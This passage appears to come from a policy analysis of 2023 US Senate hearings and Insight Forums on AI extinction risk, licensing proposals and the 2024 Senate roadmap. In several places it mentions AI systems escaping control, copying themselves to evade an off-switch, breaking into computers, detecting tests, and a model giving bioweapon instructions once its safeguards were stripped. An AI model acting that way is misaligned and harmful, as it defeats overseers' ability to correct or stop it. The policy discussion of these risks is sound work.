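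Hawley's worry overlapped with Bengio's warning that whoever controlled a very capable AI could dominate everyone else. But Hawley was thinking of companies with too much control over AI, while most of Bengio's testimony concerned a future in which nobody can adequately control it. At the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. Bengio asked for as much investment in safety as in making AI more capable.

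Klobuchar said at the start that elections were "not as much our focus today," but she asked about them, and about criminals who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money from a grandparent. Blackburn recalled that social media had harmed children even though nobody had designed it to. This was close to the researchers' point that a system can do damage its makers never intended, but Blackburn went on to discuss privacy law and the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians. She complained that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

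Klobuchar's and Blackburn's silence on extinction is weak evidence that they disbelieved the argument. Each senator had seven minutes per round, and both asked about problems for which they already had bills or constituents. Klobuchar chaired the committee that handles election law, and Blackburn represented a state with a large music industry. Loss of control had no such constituency in July 2023, so a senator who found the argument plausible could still have spent the time on something else.

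Altman next testified in Congress in May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described a hearing about beating China in the AI race, with "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers." A different committee chose that subject, so the change of tone does not show that any senator had changed their mind.

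### September 13: raised hands and an argument with Zuckerberg

More than 65 senators came to the first Insight Forum, according to Miller. When Schumer opened the second forum in October, he reminded participants that every guest at the first had raised a hand in support of a government role in regulating AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Miller that this had set a baseline, so the discussion could move on to "what" and "how." The show of hands does not indicate how many of the guests feared extinction.

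Miller lists that day's topics as elections and deepfakes, high-risk applications, the workforce, national security and privacy. The list is incomplete, since the anonymous attendee whom Jalonick and O'Brien interviewed recalled Musk and Schmidt raising existential risks. But the omission suggests that those risks took up a small part of the day.

The best-known disagreement was about misuse. The Washington Post, citing people in the room, reported that Tristan Harris told the forum his team had removed the safety controls from a model that Meta let anyone download, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone looking for such information could find it on the internet.

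Zuckerberg had a point, since Anthropic had judged that summer that AI probably added only a little to what the internet offered. But he did not answer Harris's other claim, that Meta's safeguards had failed. It would have been useful to ask next how much the model added to an ordinary web search, but the senators listening were not allowed to ask.

### December 6: Schumer's opening

By December, the hosts had given catastrophic risk its own session. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was "not to cause panic." He wanted participants to consider what guardrails, "if any," the government should adopt. He and Young would lead the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich the second, on solutions.

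Schumer recalled the pause letter and asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or could surpass the smartest humans. He expected the discussion to cover several other questions:

- What are the advantages and disadvantages of releasing models openly?
- What might follow from the push to build a superintelligent AI that people would see as a "digital god"?
- How will advanced AI systems interact with one another as people supervise them less?
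- How many more breakthroughs stand between existing models and superintelligence?
- If the United States slowed the development of AGI, would other countries do the same?

These are good questions, and they show that Schumer or his staff understood the debate. The question about AI systems interacting with less and less supervision resembles Bengio's account of people gradually handing over control. The question about other countries was an obstacle to any proposal for slowing AI down, and it mattered a great deal to Schumer. By Miller's count, he mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks at the national security forum, held the same day.

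Schumer also asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons, comparisons he found clumsy. He considered AI more dangerous than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. "Digital god" was also a religious metaphor, the kind Omaar had objected to in her written statement for the same forum.

### Thirty seconds on the end of the world

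Miller reported that Schumer opened the discussion by asking the seventeen participants to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less. In AI circles, p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. Some participants told Miller that it was "surreal" or "mind boggling" to hear such a question at a Senate forum.

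The whole round would have taken eight and a half minutes if everyone had used their full time. As Miller described the question, Schumer did not set a date, define doom, or say whether to assume that somebody would build AGI, so two people who agreed about the technology could have given very different numbers. Nobody has published a complete list of the answers, and Miller's account does not include anyone's p(hope).

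Malo Bourgon put his p(doom) somewhere in the double digits but did not think an exact number was useful. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were "all unacceptably high."

His answer may seem milder than his written statement but is compatible with it. In the statement, he called extinction the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. That claim was about what would happen if developers went ahead without a solution, while an overall estimate also has to allow for the chance that researchers find one or governments stop development in time.

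Stuart Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat of doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem." Unlike the weather, the danger from AI depends on what people choose to do about it, and some of the people making those choices were in the room. An estimate that ignores their choices could mislead them. A high number might make disaster seem inevitable, and a low one might make action seem unnecessary, even if it was low only because the forecaster expected governments to act.

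Russell was right about a single overall number, but senators deciding whether to require safety tests would still have needed to estimate how likely a disaster was with the tests and without them. In July, Bengio gave the kind of estimate that Russell's argument supports when he said the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain how he had arrived at it.

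Hodan Omaar did not give a number either. She told Miller that her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for other "hypothetical, but yet unproven, risks," and again mentioned physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. She was modest, in effect admitting that she had no special knowledge of AGI, but her comparison depends on treating AGI as the same sort of risk. The physicists had reassuring evidence from cosmic rays, and nobody had comparable evidence about AGI.

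Several people, whom Miller did not name, said their p(doom) was zero. Russell told Miller that he found this "a bit disappointing" and blamed their financial interests. Zero is a very strong claim. Even Andrew Ng, whose written estimate was among the lowest anyone gave the Senate, put the chance in his example at one in 10 million.

### The argument over near and distant dangers

After the opening round, participants discussed nuclear and biological weapons, deepfakes, competition with China, possible regulators and whether people were being alarmist. Okezue Bell of Fidutam told Miller that one of the most contentious subjects was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Participants argued less about whether anyone could build AGI, and many thought developers would do so very soon.

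Bell's account suggests that the first step of the safety researchers' argument, that very capable AI was coming, met less resistance in that room than the later steps. Some participants accepted it but preferred to work on discrimination and disinformation first. Bell said many people had presented this as a way to prevent long-term risks as well. Bell shared that view, so this account may overstate its popularity.

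Russell and others would have liked more time to discuss solutions; according to Russell, nobody had offered one. Bourgon emphasized, as common sense, that a system is risky if it can behave in ways its designers did not intend, so people need to understand much better how these systems work. With 17 guests and only two hours, there was too little time for anyone to discuss in depth how to achieve that.

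### Schumer's four points

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

1. AI has great potential if people manage it properly, but poses both immediate and long-term risks if they do not.
2. Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but only if the leading companies take a more modular and open approach.
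3. Government must create and enforce guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom, both for short-term risks such as bias and for the long-term risks discussed that day.
4. Research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk," and the federal government has a role in making sure that it happens quickly and in the United States.

The last point is the clearest sign that the argument had some effect on Schumer. His five objectives in June had not included loss of control, and in them "align" had meant agreement with democratic values. Now he used the term as safety researchers do, and spoke of existential risk as something that research could reduce. He had also gone from asking what guardrails, if any, the country needed to saying that government must create and enforce them.

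Schumer gave each side something it wanted, but not everyone in the room can have agreed with him. A person whose p(doom) is zero sees no existential risk for alignment research to reduce. Schumer's point about open source was close to the position of Ng and Casado, and hard to reconcile with Bengio's fear that terrorists would download the most capable models.

The text also does not mention any participant or exchange, so his staff could have drafted it before the forum began. It is better evidence of the position Schumer was willing to take in public than of anything he learned that morning. Supporting research was also the least controversial position available, because it would cost money but would not require any company to stop or delay anything.

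### A polite hearing

Bourgon, Russell and Omaar left the forum with different impressions. Bourgon told Miller that it was "encouraging that the conversation is happening" and that people were taking the subject seriously enough to discuss it in the Senate. Omaar, who thought the danger exaggerated, called the forum "constructive." Russell was the least satisfied, because some guests saw no risk and solutions received too little attention.

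Bourgon and Russell judged the December forum by different standards. Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff had worried about extinction for years while few politicians listened, so Bourgon saw an invitation and a serious question as progress. Russell had testified in July to a subcommittee whose chairman discussed his warnings at length. He expected the December participants to move on to what should be done, but they spent much of their time on whether there was a problem.

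All three described the other guests or the discussion in general. None of them reported what any senator besides Schumer said, or told Miller that a senator had changed position. Their accounts support the conclusion that people at the forum gave the extinction argument a fair and courteous hearing, but not that the senators believed it.

Whether senators believed the extinction argument has to be judged from what they said for themselves. The evidence is strongest for Blumenthal, who raised extinction unprompted, described scenarios of his own and returned to them. Schumer publicly accepted that there was an existential risk to reduce, but did not say how large he thought it was. For most other senators, there is no comparable evidence of belief or disbelief.

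### Who turned up

Attendance gives a rough idea of how much the wider Senate cared:

| Session in 2023 | Senators |
|---|---|
| Hearing, May 16 | 13 |
| Hearing, July 25 | 5 |
| Forum 1, September 13 | More than 65 |
| Forum 7, November 29 | The hosts and 5 others |
| Forum 8, December 6 (catastrophic risk) | The hosts and 2 others |
| Forum 9, December 6 (national security) | The hosts and 5 others |

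The two visitors to the eighth forum were Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Miller listed them as attending at least part of it, so they may not have heard the whole discussion.

Attendance had dropped long before the December forum, so the fall from 65 senators to six is weak evidence that the Senate did not care about extinction. Miller wrote that the second forum, on innovation, met with "much less fanfare," and named only three of the senators whom a reporter had seen going in. The first forum was new, lasted about twice as long as the second, and gave senators a chance to see Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman in one room. Attendance also fell at the hearings, from 13 senators at Altman's in May to five in July, when Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified.

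Senators were also busy. Padilla told the May hearing that he had been going back and forth to another committee's AI hearing, and Ossoff had to leave for a meeting at noon. Blumenthal arrived late to the July hearing because his plane had landed less than an hour before, and he noted that many colleagues were flying in that day. Some senators may have relied on their staff instead. Miller described the room for the eighth forum as more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staffers, which suggests some interest. Anyone who missed the session could also read most of the written statements.

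The seventh and ninth forums, the closest in time, are a fairer comparison. Each drew five senators besides the hosts, three more than the eighth. Their topics, copyright and national security, may have interested more senators than doomsday scenarios did, but a single conflicting committee meeting could also explain a difference of three people.

A week earlier, with three forums left, Todd Young said at an Axios event in Washington that he was encouraged and "frankly a little surprised" by how the series had gone. He had expected more disagreement about the role of government and about how far to protect workers from AI, but "there haven't been very significant disagreements." He thought labor might still divide people.

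Young's remark could not have been about the eighth forum, where estimates of the chance of disaster ran from zero to double digits, but it helps explain how the hosts could leave such a session still talking about consensus. People who disagreed completely about extinction could agree that government had a role, as long as nobody had to specify it. After the last forum, Mike Rounds told reporters that it was time for the Senate's committees to "say what they have an interest in." Committees already dealt with elections, copyright, defense and jobs, but none was clearly responsible for loss of control.

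## The dispute over licensing

Licensing would have made some part of government responsible for the most capable AI systems before they could do harm. In 2023 people used the word for four different powers:

- A developer license would let a company work on certain systems as long as it followed the rules, and government could take the license away.
- A training permit would cover one particular system, and the company would need it before building that system.
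- Release approval would come after training. The company would have to show that a finished model was safe before selling or publishing it.
- A stop power would let government halt development, order a model off the market or switch it off.

Release approval could keep the public from getting a model that helps people make biological weapons. It would come too late if a system escaped its developers' control during training, or if a thief copied it from the company's servers before release. A training permit could prevent both, but officials would have to decide before training began, when there was no system to test.

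### May 16: a company asks for a license

Sam Altman had some goodwill in Congress going into the May hearing. He had dined with dozens of members the evening before, and several told CNBC that his comments had impressed them (Fortune, 2023).

When John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman first proposed a new agency that, according to Hendrix's transcript, would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted independent experts to audit models against safety standards. Gary Marcus proposed a safety review before a model was widely released, similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of new drugs. He also wanted an agency that could recall models after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

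Dick Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) named Durbin and Lindsey Graham as senators who discussed the merits of a national regulator. Graham asked whether an agency could be more nimble than Congress. Altman and Marcus agreed it could, but Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators.

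Some senators had doubts about a licensing agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the companies they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal warned that companies would outmatch any agency that lacked money and scientists. The warm response was therefore mostly to the idea of having a regulator, and nobody settled what a company would have to prove to get a license.

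### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

By July 25, Blumenthal had decided that some kind of agency was necessary. At that day's hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he listed standards that he thought both parties could support, starting with licensing for companies engaged in high-risk development.

Bengio wanted licenses for individuals as well as organizations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. He favored a single agency because he thought Congress could not write every necessary protection into law in advance, and because the United States would need one voice in talks with other countries. Russell also supported licensing and an agency. He expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output, and thought such a technology needed a regulator. Amodei had no preference between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, because he cared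 more about the tests than about who ran them.

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their legislative framework on September 8. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint," according to Inside Privacy (2023). The framework would require licenses for developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). They would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them, according to Crowell. They would also have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, which addressed Hawley's worry about captured agencies.

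This was a developer license, as defined above. A company needed a testing program, but the framework did not set a test result that would keep a model off the market. It also put GPT-4 and facial recognition under the same scheme, although a regulator would learn little about one from a test for the other.

The idea had support outside the Senate. In June, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had told a House committee that the country might need a new organization "to license AI software." Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a database entry based on a September 2024 copy, still lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

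### September 12: what exactly would need a license?

Four days after the framework's release, Blumenthal's subcommittee discussed it with Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quotes Smith's written testimony calling the framework "a strong and positive step." According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told senators that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but could not address every issue. He did not want to move drug approval from the FDA to an AI agency, for example, so the FDA would have to learn to assess AI itself.

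Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a company would need a license to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a Boeing airliner before United Airlines can fly it. A future model, which he called "GPT-12," could go through a similar process before release. During training, the company might only have to tell an authority when the work began and ended. Smith's plan could have dealt with many kinds of misuse, but it offered little protection against a system that became dangerous while its developers were still building it.

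Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith replied that a model like GPT-4 could do perhaps 10,000 things well and cost so much that only a few companies would build one. But he said an academic might create a cheap open-source model that did only four things well, one of which could help someone make a pandemic virus. A rule based on cost or general ability would miss that model. Smith called this a "conundrum" and did not claim to have solved it.

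Dally told the senators that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction, not reality." He thought people could stay in control by keeping a human between an AI system's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. This is sensible advice for a power grid, but it depends on everyone following it. He also thought government could regulate how people used models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because most models would fit on a large USB drive and developers who could not train them in America would do it elsewhere.

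Nvidia sold the chips that companies used for training, so it had a commercial reason to prefer rules on use. Dally was still right that finished models are easy to move. Training was easier to control, because building a leading model in 2023 required expensive hardware.

Hartzog argued that Congress might settle for too little. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that are necessary but can create an illusion of safety while leaving companies' financial incentives unchanged. He wanted liability for harmful design and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. In his view, lawmakers who went straight to guardrails never asked whether a system should exist. A licensing law would meet this objection only if the regulator could permanently refuse some applications.

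Senators were less united than Blumenthal and Hawley's partnership suggested. Mazie Hirono could not see what a full measure would look like for a technology that people could use in any endeavor. Kennedy thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and expected "baby steps." His own bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would have required companies only to tell consumers when AI had generated something and who owned it.

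Hawley pressed Smith about letting 13-year-olds use Microsoft's chatbot and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

### A new agency or the existing ones

The next day, guests at the first Insight Forum also discussed whether an independent agency should oversee some aspects of AI, according to Jalonick and O'Brien. IBM's chief executive opposed licensing, consistent with Montgomery's preference for rules on particular uses.

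At the October forum, Tegmark (2023) asked for a central authority with wide powers. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, he proposed independent audits and licenses before deployment for highly capable general systems, and for narrower ones with risky uses such as critical infrastructure. Auditors would review a developer's safety and security plans before training, then the finished model. Companies would also register large training runs and large purchases or rentals of computing hardware. The authority would refuse permission to develop uncontrollable AI, at least until it was certain that adequate safeguards existed.

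Tegmark argued that such rules would protect innovation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he wrote, the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Engineers at the company that made the faulty equipment had already found the problem but failed to warn its customers. The example supports his point that an accident can hold back an industry, but the plant had a federal license at the time, so the accident is better evidence for strict inspection and incident reporting than for licensing itself.

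After the forum, Evan Smith, head of the supply-chain company Altana AI, told VentureBeat that the most extreme proposals included a new agency to "regulate and license all things AI." He did not say who proposed it. He was glad to hear "firm and persuasive objections," because he did not want five or six companies to control the technology. Tegmark's written proposal was narrower, leaving most specialized AI in finance, health care, education and employment to existing regulators.

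There is no good evidence that labor or civil-rights leaders shared a position on licensing frontier models. Several wanted similar protections for particular uses. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United asked for proof of safety before hospitals used AI on patients, which amounts to requiring approval before medical software is released. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee wanted companies to keep unsafe tools off the market, a duty that courts could enforce without a licensing system. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat he would have liked more time on specific regulatory frameworks, and that the lack of a forum focused on civil rights "continues to be a problem."

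### What developers would have to prove

The most detailed proposals for preventing a catastrophe came in December. In his statement for the eighth forum, Bengio compared powerful AI to a new drug, which regulators consider unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. He proposed requiring developers to show scientific evidence of safety before fully training or deploying a potentially catastrophic system. He expected this to make companies invest more in safety research, and he did not want the government to have to find the problems.

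The comparison has a weakness. A drug company can test its drug on a small number of volunteers before asking to sell it. A developer that needs permission for full training has only a plan and perhaps smaller or partly trained versions of its system, so the regulator would have to predict how the more capable finished system would behave.

Bengio also wanted regulators to have a secure "one-way off-switch." It could help if a developer deliberately misused a system, or earned too much from it to turn it off. The switch would work only if it reached every copy of the system, neither the company nor the system could disable it, and officials noticed the danger in time. Bengio warned that an advanced system might copy itself around the world, so the switch would work better against a reluctant company than against a system that had already escaped.

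Russell agreed that developers should prove their systems safe before release, but said that "safe" was too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. He wanted developers to prove, at a minimum, that a system would not cross certain "red lines," such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified national security information, or defaming real people. If a system crossed one, regulators would have it terminated and removed from the market, and might fine the provider.

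These rules are clearer than a general duty to be safe, but they would have been very strict in practice. Chatbots sometimes invented damaging claims about real people, so a literal ban on defamation could have taken every leading model of 2023 off the market. Russell had accepted this consequence in July, when he said the difficulty of preventing such behavior was "no excuse." Developers would also struggle to prove that a model would never reveal classified information, because they might not know what was classified.

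Bourgon wanted Congress to create an office to monitor AI risks and license frontier development, with stricter conditions as the risks grew. Until then, he proposed that the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently announced, receive the results of companies' compulsory tests and have the power to stop development in an emergency. This interim plan required less new administration than a licensing office, but it relied on officials to recognize an emergency.

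He also explained how government could use a registry of advanced AI chips to find people who ignored the rules. The registry would record each chip's location, owner, use and the size of its cluster. Eventually, an international alliance would confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. This would answer Dally's point about developers moving abroad only if countries that could otherwise make or buy such chips joined the alliance or were prevented from getting them.

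The table lists the main positions of 2023. A dash means the person is not known to have made a proposal on that point.

| Participant | During development | Before release | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | License above a capability threshold | Safety standards and independent audits | Take the license away |
| Marcus | — | Safety review like the FDA's | Recall |
| Montgomery, IBM | Opposed regulating the technology itself | Rules for particular uses | — |
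| Amodei, Anthropic | Tests at regular points | Pass safety tests | Recall |
| Russell | Supported licensing | Prove that the system will not cross red lines | Terminate and remove from the market |
| Bengio | Licenses; proof of safety before full training | Proof of safety | Regulator's off-switch |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Notice of training runs | License, like aircraft certification | Safety brakes for critical infrastructure |
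| Dally, Nvidia | Doubted that controls would work | Possible licenses for high-risk uses | Human control of critical systems |
| Hartzog | Rules on design; bans on some systems | Audits, but only alongside stronger laws | Liability |
| Tegmark | Registration; no permission for uncontrollable AI | Independent audit and license | Monitoring throughout the system's life |
| Evan Smith, Altana AI | Opposed an agency to license all AI | — | — |
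| Bourgon | License for frontier development | Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities | AI Safety Institute could stop development |
| Ng | Opposed regulating models | Rules for applications, stricter for wider reach | — |

### Could any model pass?

Every proposal for approval depends on tests, and existing tests are better at finding danger than at showing safety. Experts can show that a model is able to explain how to make a weapon by getting it to do so, but if they fail, they may not have asked in the right way. Doctors can learn something about future patients from a drug trial because human bodies are broadly alike. A general AI system will encounter situations that its testers never imagined, and it may detect that it is being tested.

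Regulators would therefore have to choose how much uncertainty to accept. No frontier model could pass if they demanded the kind of mathematical proof Russell preferred, so licensing would become an indefinite pause. But if they approved any model in which experts found nothing alarming, they would sometimes approve a dangerous one, as Amodei predicted.

The problem remained after three more years of research. A regulator relying on METR's best guess in October 2026 might have approved Anthropic's models, but one that put the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio wanted, would have had good reason to refuse, because the company's evidence could not rule out misalignment.

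Amodei suggested in July that the rules should change as testers learned more. He compared AI to the first years of flight, when engineers did not yet know what made airplanes crash. He also agreed with Blumenthal that the law should set qualifications for testers. Blumenthal recalled hearing that one company had used graduate students to look for biological dangers, while Anthropic had worked with leading specialists. Better testers would make approval more meaningful, but failing to find a danger would not prove that a system was safe.

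### The objections and the replies

Andrew Ng suspected that large companies wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Altman answered that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the most capable models, including his own, according to GeekWire (2023). Bengio put the cost of training such a model at about $100 million, so anyone who could afford one could probably also afford a safety review. This reply gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, because a fixed capability threshold will eventually cover universities and small firms. Brad Smith recognized the danger and told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

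Open models are harder to fit into a licensing system because a regulator that withdraws a license cannot recall copies already published. Bengio wanted a regulator, not a chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be released openly, and Tegmark would have made limits on publication a condition of the license. Russell wanted every open-source copy to register itself and contain code that let regulators shut it down. Anyone running the model on their own computer could try to remove that code, so deciding before publication is more credible.

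Supporters replied that this would affect very little software. Bengio, a longtime advocate of open source, told senators that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. But Dally had pointed out that an American license would not bind a developer in another country. In May 2025, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina told Altman he worried that developers in poorer countries would build on open Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

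The complaint about vague standards was fair in 2023. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework relied on words like "sophisticated" and "high-risk," and the companies' own witnesses could not tell Ossoff where to set the threshold. As a practical substitute, Bengio proposed a compute threshold that regulators would adjust as training became more efficient. This would determine which developers to inspect, but inspectors would still need a standard for passing.

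An agency might also be unable to do its job. Blumenthal cited the Federal Election Commission, which he considered far from fully effective at enforcing campaign rules. Bengio's burden of proof would save the agency some work by making companies produce the evidence, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice what a company had left out. Private lawsuits could deter many ordinary harms even if industry captured the agency, but they would come too late for a catastrophe.

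The objections about incumbents, open models and agency staff are mostly reasons to write a license carefully. The lack of adequate tests is more serious, because even a well-funded and independent agency would find it hard to decide when to award a license without them. That does not mean government should approve everything, since a company would also find it hard to show that its next model is safe.

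### Altman changes his mind

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing. According to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process" like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said America needed to have the technology people most wanted to use in order to influence the world.

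Cruz's wording invited that answer, and a person could support light licensing while opposing a heavy-handed version. Even so, the answer was a real change from two years earlier, when Altman's first recommendation was an agency to license powerful AI. He talked to Cruz about competition and did not address whether the dangers that had once seemed to justify a license had shrunk.

When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid that it could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He added that people who board an airplane want to trust that it is safe without testing it themselves. They can trust it partly because the government certifies airplanes before they carry passengers.

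Brad Smith, who testified beside him, had changed his position at least as much. In 2023 he had used aircraft certification as his model for licensing AI. Now he warned Cruz against "preapproval requirements," including at the state level, saying they would slow innovation.

These reversals are some evidence against the theory that big companies saw licensing mainly as protection from competitors. If licensing had promised them a lasting advantage, they would have had reason to keep asking for it. But they may have decided by 2025 that they no longer needed the protection, or that a hostile Congress would never offer it on good terms.

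Schatz told the hearing that he did not think anyone on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval, but senators from both parties soon moved closer to it.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they took part and gave the department the information it requested, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. The bill was firmer than the 2023 framework in that the government would organize the tests, but it did not require developers to pass them. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

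Three larger proposals followed in 2026. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It comes closest to what Marcus and Brad Smith described in 2023.
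- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, contains a power to block models but no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly applies before release, when Bengio and Bourgon most wanted government to be able to act. The MONITOR Act would let a regulator refuse approval, but the regulator would need to decide what evidence was enough to grant it.

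Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In 2023 Amodei had told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. The leaked draft would leave a model on the market if nobody could establish its safety, whereas Bengio's rule would have prevented its release.

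## What the Senate's 2024 roadmap kept and left out

On May 15, 2024, five months after the last forum, the four host senators published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The document is 31 pages long (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The recommendations fill 16 pages, and most of the rest is an appendix that lists the participants and summarizes each forum.

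The roadmap is a nonbinding set of "areas of consensus" that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group thought deserved the attention of the Senate's committees. Most of its sentences encourage a committee to consider, explore or develop something, and a committee can consider a law and still decide against it. A few items are firmer. For example, the senators wrote that they supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, and they named several bills they liked. Where they asked a committee only to look into a subject, they probably could not agree on more.

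### The $32 billion

In the recommendation that attracted the most attention, the senators encouraged the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to reach, as soon as possible, "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation." This was a spending target, and Congress would still have had to vote for the money.

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that had proposed $8 billion for fiscal year 2024, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. According to the working group's summary of the October forum, all the participants agreed that government should spend at least that much on AI research and development. The senators used the word "innovation," which covers more than research. Their priorities include modernizing the government's computer systems and helping local election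 offices with cybersecurity. They also wanted money for defense, but gave no amount.

In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the senators had listed many things to fund without saying how much of the $32 billion each would get. He thought computer chips could absorb most of it. The list includes AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the new AI Safety Institute, but these could have received a large share of the money or almost none.

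### Long-term risk, testing and open models

In their introduction, the senators named "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form the group. After that, they avoided such language. Mowshowitz noticed that "existential" and "catastrophic" each appear once, in the appendix, and that "extinction" never appears. He also found no reference to people losing control of AI.

The roadmap has a little over a page on safeguarding against AI risks and more than four on innovation. In the safeguarding passage, the working group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any "that cannot meet industry standards." Schumer had said in December that government must create and enforce guardrails, but under the roadmap companies would follow their industry's standards voluntarily, with no penalty for ignoring them.

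The senators asked committees to work out which circumstances would justify requiring a model to be evaluated before release. They did not say who should do the testing, what would count as passing, or whether a company could release a model that failed.

The senators were clearer about which systems any rules should cover. Participants had suggested sorting systems by the computation used to train them, by their number of adjustable parameters, or by use. The senators preferred rules based on what a model can do, which was closer to the safety researchers' view than to Andrew Ng's preference for regulating applications. Where tests could not measure a model's abilities well enough, committees could explore "proxy metrics" in the meantime. These could include a compute threshold, which Bengio had recommended and Ng had opposed.

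On open models, the senators asked committees only to investigate the consequences of different ways of releasing AI, from fully closed to fully open. Ng and Martin Casado could welcome the fact that the senators proposed no restriction, while Bengio could be glad they hadn't ruled one out.

### AGI, chips and export controls

The roadmap discusses AGI in its passage on national security. The working group acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about AGI and noted disagreement about what the term meant. It asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. A request to study the danger could satisfy people who disagreed about how large it was. At the December forum, Hodan Omaar had asked for an agreed definition and tests, although she thought fears of AGI were exaggerated.

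In the same passage, the senators wanted a way to decide "when, or if," the United States should restrict exports of powerful AI systems themselves, in addition to the chips used to train them. They also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They based this idea on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The developer of a classified frontier model could not publish it for anyone to download, so classification could limit open release more severely than many licensing plans. However, the senators presented the idea as protection against foreign adversaries and said nothing about a model that its own developers could not control.

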